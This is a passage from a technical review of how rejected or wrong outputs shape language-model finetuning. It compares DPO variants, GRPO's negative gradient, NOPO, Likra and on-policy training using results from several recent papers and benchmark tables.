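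The baseline was SFT on the written solutions. Training on correct solutions sampled from the finetuned model worked as well as SFT on twice as many problems. Adding wrong solutions through a version of DPO worked as well as SFT on eight times as many problems.

The eight-fold figure refers to the amount of data, and the corresponding gain in accuracy is more modest. In the paper's experiments, SFT's error rate fell roughly as D^(−0.15) on GSM8K and D^(−0.05) on MATH, where D is the number of synthetic problems. At those rates, eight times the data cuts errors by about 27 per cent on GSM8K and 10 per cent on MATH. The method needs fewer problems, but it may not save computing time because finding the faulty steps takes many extra samples.

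The gain depended on a way of choosing pairs that the team calls per-step DPO:

1. Sample wrong solutions from the SFT model.
2. After each step of a wrong solution, let the model complete the solution several times and record how often it reaches the right answer.
3. Find the first step after which the model can seldom recover, and cut the solution off there.
4. Run DPO with a correct solution as the preferred output and the cut-off solution as the rejected one.

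A step's advantage is the change it makes in the model's chance of success. If the model succeeds 60 per cent of the time before a step and 10 per cent after it, the advantage is −0.5.

Standard DPO, which paired whole right solutions with whole wrong ones, did not improve on SFT, so using a negative gradient to make wrong answers less likely was not sufficient. Setlur and colleagues explain that contrasting whole solutions makes every step of the right one more likely, even irrelevant steps, and every step of the wrong one less likely, even correct steps.

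They argue that well-placed penalties help a model unlearn "spurious" steps, which appear in correct solutions without contributing to the answer. In one problem, Betty needs $100 for a wallet and has half of it. One solution reached the right final answer but also computed 100 × 2 = 200, an irrelevant step. A checker that tests only the final answer accepts this solution, and SFT then teaches the model to write such steps, which may cause errors on other problems.

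To test this, the team inserted spurious steps into solutions that still ended correctly. Training on these solutions produced a worse model than the original SFT model. Per-step DPO, using wrong solutions sampled from the worse model, then improved accuracy by more than 6 per cent. In an artificial path-finding task, however, per-step DPO helped a lightly trained SFT model but not one that had memorised its training data. The memorised steps led to right answers on the training problems, so their advantages looked high.

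The team's theory supports the negative gradient less than their results might suggest. They prove that DPO on suitably chosen step-level pairs has the same ideal solution as a form of reinforcement learning that multiplies the log-likelihood of each step by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage. These weights are always positive, so the objective never directly lowers the likelihood of bad steps but raises it very little. With β = 0.1, the faulty step above gets a weight of about 0.007, while a neutral step gets 1. By this account, the gain comes from knowing which steps matter. The theorem covers only the ideal solution, so a negative gradient could still help a model approach it with limited data.

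Later studies have mostly moved from fixed pairs to fresh samples, and several still vary the penalty within an answer. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), for example, adjusts the strength of the update for each token. It finds that training on right answers sharpens reasoning the model already uses, while training on wrong answers encourages exploration, and that both are needed.

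### When the penalty reaches correct steps

GRPO normally applies the same penalty to every token of a wrong answer. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that this can limit how much training raises the likelihood of right answers to the same problem. They sampled eight answers to each problem and kept the problems that had both right and wrong answers. For each problem, they started from the same model, made one GRPO update on that problem alone, and measured the change in the log-likelihood of its right answers.

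For many problems, the right answers barely became more likely, and for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a significant share became less likely. The team calls this "lazy likelihood displacement". When they set the negative advantages to zero, the likelihood of the right answers usually rose much more. But on some problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B it rose less, so the negative gradient can also help.

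The smallest gains occurred when a wrong answer was nearly right. One problem was to count the odd primes below 30. In one wrong answer, the model listed the primes and the odd numbers and correctly looked for the numbers in both lists, but it left out 29 and counted eight instead of nine. GRPO lowered the probability of the whole answer, including the sound steps it shared with right answers.

GRPO penalises a wrong answer most heavily on problems that the model usually solves, where the wrong answer may well share most of its steps with the right ones. If a fraction p of the answers to a problem are right, GRPO gives each right answer a weight of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and each wrong one a weight of p/√(p(1 − p)). With six right answers out of eight, these weights are 0.58 and 1.73.

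Deng and colleagues correct this one token at a time. For each token of a wrong answer, they add up its similarity to the tokens of the right answers:

$$s = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} \alpha_k \; h_{i,k} \cdot h^-$$

Here h⁻ is the hidden embedding from which the model predicts the wrong answer's token, and h with indices i and k is the embedding for token k of right answer i. The coefficient α measures how similar the model's prediction errors are at the two positions. A high score means that lowering this token's probability would also lower the probability of the right answers. The method, negative token hidden reward (NTHR), reduces the penalty on tokens whose score exceeds a threshold. In the prime-number problem, the high-scoring tokens included "odd", "prime" and "intersection".

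The team trained on MATH problems and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, using one answer per problem:

| Model | No training | GRPO | GRPO without negative gradient | GRPO with NTHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Ins | 9.5 | 11.7 | – | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Ins | 23.1 | 27.0 | – | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 41.1 | 39.8 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.4 | 33.9 | – | 36.3 |

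NTHR raised every model's average score, but the gains depend heavily on small test sets. The 3B model's 2.4-point gain comes entirely from the AMC benchmark, where its score rose from 35.0 to 47.5 per cent. On MATH500 and Olympiad problems, the model scored lower than with ordinary GRPO.

Removing the negative gradient made the sampled correct answers more likely but lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, so here too the likelihood of particular good answers was a poor guide to performance.

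### Other models and unfamiliar code problems

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, test whether the benefits of lowering the probability of wrong answers carry over to benchmarks outside the training data. Their starting point is that a program that fails a valid test is certainly wrong, but one that passes every available test may still contain a bug. Among Qwen3-4B's programs that passed the public tests, about 21 per cent were wrong on the CodeContests benchmark and 65 per cent on TACO. Such errors also persist through training, because the same wrong program passes on every attempt, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out. That paper cites an audit in which the tests for 25 to 28.5 per cent of code tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

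Their method, NOPO, lowers the probability of failed answers but does not directly raise the probability of passing ones. It multiplies the NPO loss described earlier by the share of the 16 sampled answers that passed. If four pass, the penalties have a quarter of their full strength. If none pass, training skips the problem, because there is no sign that the freed probability would go to better answers.

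The table shows results for Qwen3-4B after training on CodeContests. The last column averages three other programming benchmarks.

| Training | CodeContests, k = 1 | CodeContests, k = 512 | Other benchmarks, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 51.1 | 23.7 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 48.5 | 23.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 63.6 | 27.7 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 67.0 | 29.5 |

Training with GRPO on CodeContests improved results on that benchmark but not, on average, on the others. The two methods that emphasise wrong answers kept part of their improvement on the other benchmarks. Training on LiveCodeBench instead gave the same pattern. Of the reasoning experiments, these come closest to testing whether negative training generalises to new inputs.

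The comparison does not isolate the negative gradient, however. GRPO also rewarded wrong programs that passed the tests, which could have taught the model shortcuts specific to CodeContests. The transfer scores allow 16 attempts, which favours methods that keep answers varied. With one attempt on CodeContests, GRPO was far ahead, and Weighted-REINFORCE scored below the untrained model. The other benchmarks also contain programming problems, so the shift is much smaller than one from code to legal advice, for example.

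Xu and colleagues tested Zhu and colleagues' negative-only method and the plain NPO loss, which both lower the probability of wrong answers without NOPO's extra weighting. Both worked less well than NOPO on the training benchmark and on unseen ones. The most successful version of negative-only training therefore still requires a count of the answers that passed.

There is less evidence from other model families, because the comparisons by Zhu, Deng and Xu and their colleagues all use Qwen models or models built on them. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that after GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can do worse than the 1.5B version at large k, and finds consistent learning dynamics in a 3B Llama model. This extends the evidence about GRPO's effects to another model family, but not the finding that wrong answers alone are enough.

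Training on wrong answers can also help without lowering their probability. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) used incorrect reasoning as the SFT target and found higher pass@k on unfamiliar benchmarks than with correct reasoning.

### From wrong answers to rejected ones

A wrong answer in a reasoning task is wrong regardless of the model's other answers, whereas a rejected output in preference data is only worse than the output it was paired with. Rewards in RLHF can also be relative, since, as Zhu and colleagues note, the sign of an answer's reward can depend on the rest of its batch. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer leaves more for other answers that may be right. But when both replies in a preference pair are good, training against the rejected one can shift probability to replies worse than either.

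Training on wrong answers stops changing the model on a problem once the model always answers it correctly. Preference training also lacks this natural stopping point, because a judge can rank any two replies, even if both are good. DPO's weight w eventually weakens the update, but it does so whether or not the rejected reply was bad.

Deng and colleagues' near-misses are probably a better guide to preference data than clear failures, because two replies to a chat request often differ only in tone, length or one detail. Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is an extreme case of this similarity. It may also be harder to tell which part of a rejected reply to penalise, because a judge's choice does not identify the sentence that decided it.

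Most preference datasets are also fixed, whereas the results from training only on wrong answers depend on fresh samples. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* shows that lowering the probability of stored bad answers without safeguards eventually drives logits towards minus infinity. Early stopping, a changed baseline and a KL penalty all help, but they work by partly or fully ignoring the bad answers.

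Several methods for stale data accept this cost:

- AsymRE lowers the reward baseline so that right answers count for more. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this amounts to adding a term that imitates an older version of the model.
- *ASymPO* (2026) divides each answer's loss by its average negative log-probability per token, so that improbable answers cause smaller updates.

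*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that AsymRE averaged 48.4 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4 per cent for GRPO. GRPO scored higher on all three sets of AMC and AIME competition problems, so giving more weight to right answers did not help on every benchmark, even with stale data.

The results on reasoning should carry over best to preferences that can be judged pass or fail, such as whether a reply contains dangerous instructions or breaks a required format. A judge can identify such failures reliably, and many acceptable replies remain once the model avoids them. For style or helpfulness, a developer would first have to know that the rejected reply was bad, not just worse than the preferred one. Pass@k also has no direct equivalent for these preferences, because a user who receives one reply doesn't benefit from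 a better one the model might have written in another attempt, unless a reward model can select it.

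## Which rejected outputs are worth training against

A preference pair teaches a model through the difference between its two outputs. For example, the right answer to the school science question "Which substance is a compound?" is "table salt". Rejecting "salt water" teaches the model that a mixture is not a compound, while rejecting "is playing the piano" teaches it to avoid text that doesn't answer the question, which it hardly needs to learn.

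Suppose a simple scoring rule weights three features of an answer: whether it uses scientific vocabulary, whether it fits the question and whether it is correct. The weights start at zero. Each training step equally raises the weights of the features that the preferred answer has and the rejected one lacks. Training stops when "table salt" scores 6 points higher than the rejected answer.

| Rejected answer | Features it lacks | Final weight on correctness |
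|---|---|---|
| "salt water" | Correctness | 6 |
| "reduce the energy requirements" | Fit, correctness | 3 |
| "is playing the piano" | All three | 2 |

On a new question, a right answer and a plausible wrong one differ only in correctness, so the right answer leads by 6, 3 or 2 points, depending on which rejected output was used in training. The margin on the training pair is the same in all three cases, but training against the near miss makes the rule give the most weight to correctness.

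### Wrong answers in a separate model

Hamdan and Yuret measured how much a model can learn from wrong answers with a method they call Likra, short for likelihood ratio. They train two versions of a base model with ordinary SFT, one on right answers and the other on wrong ones. To answer a multiple-choice question q, they score each option a by

$$s(a) = \log \pi_{\text{right}}(a \mid q) - \log \pi_{\text{wrong}}(a \mid q)$$

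and choose the highest. If each version matched the true distribution of its kind of answer, Bayes' rule would make this score the log-odds that the option is right, up to a constant.

Neither version is trained with a negative gradient, since training the second raises the probability of wrong answers. Likra therefore tests how much information wrong answers contain, but not whether lowering their probability in a single model is a good way to use that information. Likra can't easily generate text, so all the tests are multiple-choice. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ARC-Challenge, which consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text.

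| Model and test | No finetuning | SFT on right answers | Likra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Challenge | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

On ARC-Challenge, SFT gained less than one point on average each time the number of right answers doubled, while Likra's accuracy jumped as the number of wrong answers rose from 64 to 256. Going from 64 to 128 took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 points. Likra's curve looked much the same when the base model replaced the version trained on right answers. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that so few wrong answers can't have taught the model science and must have brought out knowledge it already had.

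The Likra experiments then varied the wrong answers. Wrong options from the same question worked best, ahead of answers from other questions. Even unrelated HellaSwag text brought accuracy to 70 per cent, above SFT's 66.3. Such text contains no information about scientific mistakes, so roughly 4 points of Likra's 15-point lead over SFT probably come from something else. One possibility is that the subtraction cancels the advantage that common phrases have in any language model.

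Some of the rest may come from the style of the wrong options. For example, a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and the second version could learn to recognise that model's writing. Recognising it would also help on the test questions, which came from the same benchmark as the training questions, but not on questions from elsewhere.

### Generating plausible mistakes

Ordinary sampling produces many wrong answers that are easy to spot. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to make convincing mistakes in mathematics. They first built a reward model that scores the quality of a solution. They then ran GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward that favours wrong final answers:

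$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r\, r_{\text{quality}} + \lambda_c\, r_{\text{reasoning}} & \text{well formatted, wrong} \\ \lambda_c\, r_{\text{reasoning}} & \text{well formatted, right} \\ -1 & \text{badly formatted} \end{cases}$$

Here r_quality is the reward model's score, r_reasoning is another language model's rating of the reasoning, and the λs are weights. The format rule stops the generator from producing a "wrong" output merely by leaving out the final answer.

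DPO used the generated mistakes as rejected outputs and the target model's own correct solutions as preferred outputs. The target models had already been trained with GRPO on mathematics. Baselines included GRPO alone and DPO with ordinary sampled mistakes. The team tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems and on two sets of science questions outside the training domain, ARC and the graduate-level GPQA.

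| Target model | Training | Mathematics, average | ARC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 38.0 | 85.7 | 39.9 |
| | + DPO, sampled mistakes | 37.8 | 85.9 | 35.9 |
| | + DPO, plausible mistakes | 38.5 | 90.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 28.8 | 80.7 | 32.3 |
| | + DPO, sampled mistakes | 25.8 | 75.9 | 21.2 |
| | + DPO, plausible mistakes | 29.1 | 81.1 | 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRPO | 19.1 | 69.8 | 30.8 |
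| | + DPO, sampled mistakes | 18.5 | 78.5 | 21.2 |
| | + DPO, plausible mistakes | 19.6 | 69.0 | 31.3 |

Training against plausible mistakes beat training against sampled ones in eight of the nine comparisons. Its advantage over GRPO alone is much smaller. Di and colleagues report an average improvement of 2.03 per cent, but the individual scores for the larger Qwen model show a gain of about half a point on mathematics. Outside mathematics the results are mixed. The same model gained almost 5 points on ARC and lost 3.5 on GPQA, though the GPQA loss is only seven of 198 questions.

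The plausible mistakes were mostly errors of knowledge, such as a misapplied theorem, while the sampled ones were mostly errors of logic. Part of the benefit could come from this difference, or from the generator's style. There is also no baseline trained with SFT on the preferred solutions alone, which would show how much the rejected ones added.

An ablation gives clearer evidence that a convincing rejected answer helps only if it is wrong. When the team stopped requiring the generator's answers to be wrong and ran DPO on the original Qwen 7B model, the model's mathematics average fell from 33.3 to 27.0 and its average on the two science tests fell from 57.9 to 49.8. With the full reward, which includes that requirement, the averages rose to 34.5 and 61.8.

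In *DIARC*, Yang, Li and Wang (2026) built near misses for a different ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. They shifted or distorted the correct grid, reversed part of the program that produced it, or had GPT-5.4 edit the rule. DPO after SFT raised a Qwen3 model's score from 96.3 to 97.0 per cent on the original benchmark and from 30.8 to 33.1 per cent on its harder successor. However, the best grid distortion varied between models, and the headline scores use the best one for each test. On the harder benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored worse with three of four kinds of distortion than with SFT alone.

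### How much the quality of the preferred output matters

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a conclusion that seems to contradict these results: the quality of the preferred outputs largely determines how well DPO works, and that of the rejected ones matters little. Part of the argument is theoretical. Let π⁺ and π⁻ be the distributions of preferred and rejected outputs, drawn independently of each other. The ideal DPO solution, given earlier for rejected outputs from the reference model, then has the general form

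$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y \mid x)}{\pi^-(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The fraction is the same likelihood ratio that Likra uses to score answers. According to the argument, two very different sets of rejected outputs give about the same ratio for the outputs that matter if the sets differ only where preferred outputs are rare.

The formula itself treats the two distributions symmetrically, though. For a right answer a and a near miss b, the reference model's odds of a over b are multiplied by

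$$\left(\frac{\pi^+(a \mid x)}{\pi^+(b \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi^-(b \mid x)}{\pi^-(a \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose a is 10 times as common as b among the preferred outputs. If the rejected outputs are mostly nonsense, and a and b are equally rare among them, the expression in brackets is 10. If b is 20 times as common as a among the rejected outputs, the expression is 200. With β = 0.1, it is raised to the power of 10, so even the smaller value would all but eliminate b, the near miss. The ideal solution therefore hardly depends on which rejected outputs were used. Actual training stops far short of that solution, but training against near misses may bring the model closer to it in the same number of steps.

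A second theorem concerns online DPO, in which the preferred outputs stay fixed and the model being trained generates the rejected ones. When β is small, the weight w is roughly the same for every pair. As in REINFORCE, lowering the probability of all the model's fresh samples with equal weight has no effect on average. Training is then approximately SFT on the preferred outputs with a small penalty for departing from the reference model, so a negative gradient on outputs chosen without regard to quality adds almost nothing.

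A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt from best to worst, and the team ran DPO on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows their UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. AlpacaEval 2 measures a length-controlled win rate on chat requests, MMLU tests knowledge of many subjects, and IFEval checks whether the model follows instructions such as a required word count.

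| Preferred / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |
| Best / model's own samples (online DPO) | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 |
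| SFT on best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 |

Changing the preferred answer moved the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answer moved it by only 2.9. Improving the preferred answer also widens the quality gap between the two, so the researchers separated these effects. Better preferred answers added 7 to 9 points when the gap was held nearly constant, while a wider gap added only about 1 point when the preferred answers were identical. On the other two tests, the preferred and rejected answers affected scores about equally.

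The comparison with SFT is more relevant to generalisation. On chat requests, SFT on the best answers scored higher than three of the four DPO runs with stored rejected answers. All four runs scored higher than SFT on MMLU and IFEval, which are less like the training prompts. Online DPO, whose negative gradient is uninformative, scored close to SFT on both. Rejected answers of known lower quality may therefore help a model keep or extend other abilities, although most of the differences are small.

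These findings don't refute the ones about near misses, because the studies vary different things. Hamdan and Yuret, like Di and colleagues, vary how plausible a wrong answer is. The findings here come from varying the rejected answer's reward-model score, and a high-scoring answer may be a good one paired with a better one. Training against good answers can do harm, which may be why the worst rejected answers gave the best results.

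Even in this study, the source of the rejected answers mattered more than their score. Mixing in 10 per cent on-policy data, with rejected answers sampled from the model itself, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, although the average quality of the preferred answers stayed the same. When the preferred answers were poorer, the same change added only 1.9 points.

### Pairs with nearly equal ratings

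Developers often discard pairs whose two answers have similar ratings, because the preference may be noise. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted UltraFeedback pairs by rating difference and trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels. The model did worse as the difference got smaller.

Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the pairs with larger differences first and then SFT on the preferred answers of the closest 7,387 pairs. These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

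| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| SFT on all preferred answers | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| SFT on preferred and rejected answers | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 7.7 |

MixDPO did not score highest on every benchmark. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the Llama model scored 16.6 per cent with MixDPO and 20.4 with DPO. The SFT stage also has to be short. When it covered about half the pairs, the Llama model's score on AlpacaEval 2 dropped to 3.8.

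SFT on all the preferred answers barely helped Mistral and severely damaged the Llama model, whereas in the data-quality study SFT on the best answers performed almost as well as DPO. Pang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's preferred answers are not good enough to imitate. The data-quality team had chosen the best of five answers per prompt, some of them from other models. The Llama model's drop to 0.3 is so severe that unsuitable training settings may also have contributed.

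Good preferred answers are not always enough for DPO either. Pang and colleagues ran it on 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same high rating. The Llama model's score fell to 2.7, while Mistral's rose to 4.2.

Answers with similar ratings do not necessarily have similar text. Pang and colleagues expected them to, but pairs with closer ratings tended to have answers that were further apart in meaning, as measured by numerical representations of the texts. Very different replies can be equally good, and a single detail can ruin a reply that is nearly identical to a good one. Likelihood displacement depends on similarity between the texts, so it may not explain why DPO did badly on closely rated pairs. Remedies for displacement did not help. Filtering by the CHES similarity score gave 6.2 or 8.1 on AlpacaEval 2, depending on how many pairs remained, and adding an SFT term gave 4.3, all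 below ordinary DPO's 9.4.

### Code completions that differ by one name

In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of outputs with similar text, where the rejected output contains a definite error. Their models fill a gap in a program, given the code before and after it. The preferred output is the line the developer wrote. To create the rejected output, three OpenAI models altered that line by inventing a method, argument, variable or import that the project doesn't contain.

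They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on about 100,000 such pairs. SFT used only the developers' lines, while DPO and ORPO used both sides of each pair. The table gives the percentage of gaps the models filled exactly as the developer had. Delulu is a benchmark for invented names, and SAFIM API tests ordinary calls to software libraries.

| Training | Delulu, 7B | Delulu, 7B, cut to length | SAFIM API, 7B | Delulu, 3B |
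|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 | 48.8 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| SFT | 61.7 | 61.8 | 72.6 | 58.7 |
| ORPO | 62.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 59.7 |
| DPO | 24.2 | 25.8 | 38.1 | 13.3 |

ORPO's loss contains an SFT term, so comparing it with SFT shows roughly what the rejected lines added. With 1,950 test gaps, each 7B score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so ORPO's 0.7-point lead over SFT is within the noise.

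Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse mainly to the model writing past the end of the gap, which fails an exact match even if the first line is right. This is plausibly because both lines in a pair end with the same end-of-text marker, so the half of the DPO update that raises the marker's probability largely cancels the half that lowers it. SFT and ORPO raise that probability directly.

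But failure to stop at the right line explains little of DPO's low score on Delulu. Cutting each output to the correct number of lines raised the score by only 1.6 points and left it 23 points below the untrained model's. DPO had evidently damaged the content of the lines as well. Displacement could do this, because each gap has a single accepted answer and the rejected line shares nearly all its tokens with that answer. Confirming this would require comparing the likelihoods of the developers' lines before and after training. DPO still did better than SFT on a small set of Python gaps several lines long, where the 3B model scored 19.5 per cent after DPO and 11.0 after SFT, which had trained it to write only short completions.

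The second part of their explanation is that SFT was enough because the rejected lines were well chosen for difficulty, so the preferred lines already contained most of the preference information. The team did not select the main training set by difficulty, but did so in a separate experiment with three language models as judges. The more judges an invented line fooled, the harder the team rated that gap. SFT on 5,000 developers' lines scored 32.7 per cent on Delulu with easy gaps, 37.4 with medium ones and 37.7 with hard ones.

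Near misses may thus help in choosing training data, even if they are not included in it. The evidence is weak, because all three models did worse than the untrained one, and 5,000 random lines from the same pool gave only 18.7. With about 16,600 lines per group, the results for the three levels of difficulty were within a point of each other.

### Why the most informative pairs are also the riskiest

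A near miss is informative because it overlaps with the preferred output, but that overlap also means that training against the near miss can lower the preferred output's probability, an effect called displacement. If the three features of the science answers stood in for a model's hidden embeddings, the CHES score of Razin and colleagues would be −1 for "salt water", −2 for "reduce the energy requirements" and −3 for "is playing the piano". A higher score predicts more displacement, so the "salt water" pair, which is the most informative about correctness, also has the highest predicted displacement.

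Whether this exposure does harm seems to depend on what else keeps the preferred output likely. In the grid puzzles, SFT had taught the model the correct grids before DPO began. Di and colleagues used correct solutions that the target model had written, so these solutions were already fairly likely, and mathematics allows many wordings of a correct solution. ORPO's SFT term kept raising the probability of the developers' lines. DPO on the code pairs had no such term, and any probability that moved away from the developer's line counted as a failure.

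Developers can also limit the negative training signal to the wrong part of the output, as Deng and colleagues do with token weights in reinforcement learning. For an edited line of code, developers already know which name was changed, so a similar rule would not need a similarity score.

Another option is to use near misses to train a model that does not write the answers, such as the second version of the model in Likra or the reward model in RLHF. Lin and colleagues' results favour separate reward models for ranking unfamiliar outputs, although they did not test near misses on their own.

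## Explanations of better generalisation that do not need a negative gradient

The best-known comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning change several factors at once, and researchers have since tried to find out which ones matter. Most of these follow-up studies use tasks with checkable answers instead of preference pairs. But the factors they examine also differ between SFT and preference-based finetuning, so each could explain better generalisation without the model learning from rejected outputs.

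### Training on the model's own outputs

On-policy methods train on outputs that the model already gives some probability, so learning a new task may disturb less of what the model could already do. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, base this argument on forgetting, the loss of performance on old tasks when a model learns a new one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For both SFT and GRPO, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on new and old tasks. GRPO improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones, even without a KL penalty. With SFT, larger gains on the new tasks came with larger losses on the old ones.

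GRPO trains on the model's own outputs and also has a negative gradient. To separate the two, the team trained the Qwen model on the science questions in four ways:

| Source of the outputs | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |
| The model being trained | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |

Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that on-policy data reduces forgetting and the negative gradient does not. They tested 1–0 REINFORCE, which gives right answers a coefficient of 1 and wrong ones 0, so it amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers. They also tested SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, with wrong answers from another model as the rejected outputs. Models trained with 1–0 REINFORCE forgot roughly as little as those trained with GRPO, while models trained with SimPO forgot roughly as much as those trained with SFT.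 The conclusion contradicts a concurrent study by Lai and colleagues, which Shenfeld and colleagues describe as crediting negative examples.

The match between 1–0 REINFORCE and GRPO is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of baseline does not change the expected update when samples are fresh. The two methods should therefore behave alike even though only one has negative coefficients. The comparison of SimPO with SFT is more relevant to preference pairs, because both methods train on fixed data. Lowering the probability of wrong answers did not reduce forgetting in that comparison either, but it covered only one task, one small model and one loss.

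The proposed mechanism is that on-policy training finds a solution close to the original model. Suppose, as before, that outputs A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and that B and C are right. Keeping only the right samples gives B a probability of 0.71 and C 0.29. The KL divergence of this distribution from the original is 1.05 nats, the smallest possible for a distribution that always gives a right answer. SFT on the answers of an annotator who always writes C would train the model towards a distribution 2.30 nats away.

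Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea on a small network that learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so the task had many equally good solutions. The KL divergence between the original and finetuned networks on the new task explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothing. The corresponding figure for the language models was 71 per cent. When the team trained the small network with SFT on labels chosen to keep this divergence as low as possible, it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on outputs from a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old one. A negative gradient was therefore unnecessary once the training data contained suitable answers, although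 it may have helped to produce them.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its version of REINFORCE also used rewards of 0 and 1, so it had no negative coefficients. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's gain on the new task and its average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

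| Training | Instruction following, gain | Loss elsewhere | Countdown arithmetic, gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.2 | 27.8 | 25.5 | 36.4 |
| REINFORCE | 17.8 | 7.7 | 7.5 | −0.8 |
| GRPO | 18.4 | 3.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

On Countdown, where the model combines given numbers to reach a target, REINFORCE learned far less than GRPO. GRPO subtracts a baseline, which creates the negative coefficients and may have helped the model learn by reducing noise. REINFORCE's low forgetting on Countdown is less impressive, because a model that learns little may also change little. The comparison is fairer on instruction following, where the two methods gained about the same. REINFORCE forgot somewhat more than GRPO there, but much less than SFT.

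Their other key experiment used only SFT. When the Qwen models wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch, SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. Training on answers drawn only once, from the initial model, still caused severe forgetting. The SFT procedure never directly lowered the probability of a wrong answer, so this experiment is the strongest evidence that fresh data alone can prevent much of SFT's forgetting.

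### Remembering old tasks and solving harder ones

Low forgetting is not evidence of a small generalisation gap. A model may score 60 per cent on old tasks both before and after training and still fail on a harder version of the task it has just learned.

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, found different causes for the two. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama models to match the next-token probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. They varied whether the teacher or the student wrote the training text, keeping the rest of the training the same within each comparison. They also varied the learning rate and whether the loss was forward or reverse KL divergence.

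Forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. At the lower rate, the average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. At a rate five times higher, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whichever model wrote the text. Some of the forgetting that other studies attribute to SFT could therefore come from using a higher learning rate for SFT than for reinforcement learning.

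Chen, Razin and colleagues partly answer this. When they lowered the learning rate for SFT on a model's own initial answers, the model forgot less but did not reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs. The students in the other study learned well at a low rate, perhaps because the teacher gave them a full probability distribution at every token instead of a single text to copy.

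Piskorz and colleagues found that students generalised better to harder problems when they trained on text they had generated themselves. They trained the students on a three-number version of Countdown and tested them on a four-number version. Pass@k accuracy was 10 to 15 per cent higher when the students had trained on their own text, for both forward and reverse KL.

Adding a downward push cannot explain this advantage, because both sides of the comparison had one. Under forward KL, for example, training lowers the student's probability for any token where it exceeds the teacher's, whether the student or the teacher generated the text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that on-policy data can improve generalisation by itself.

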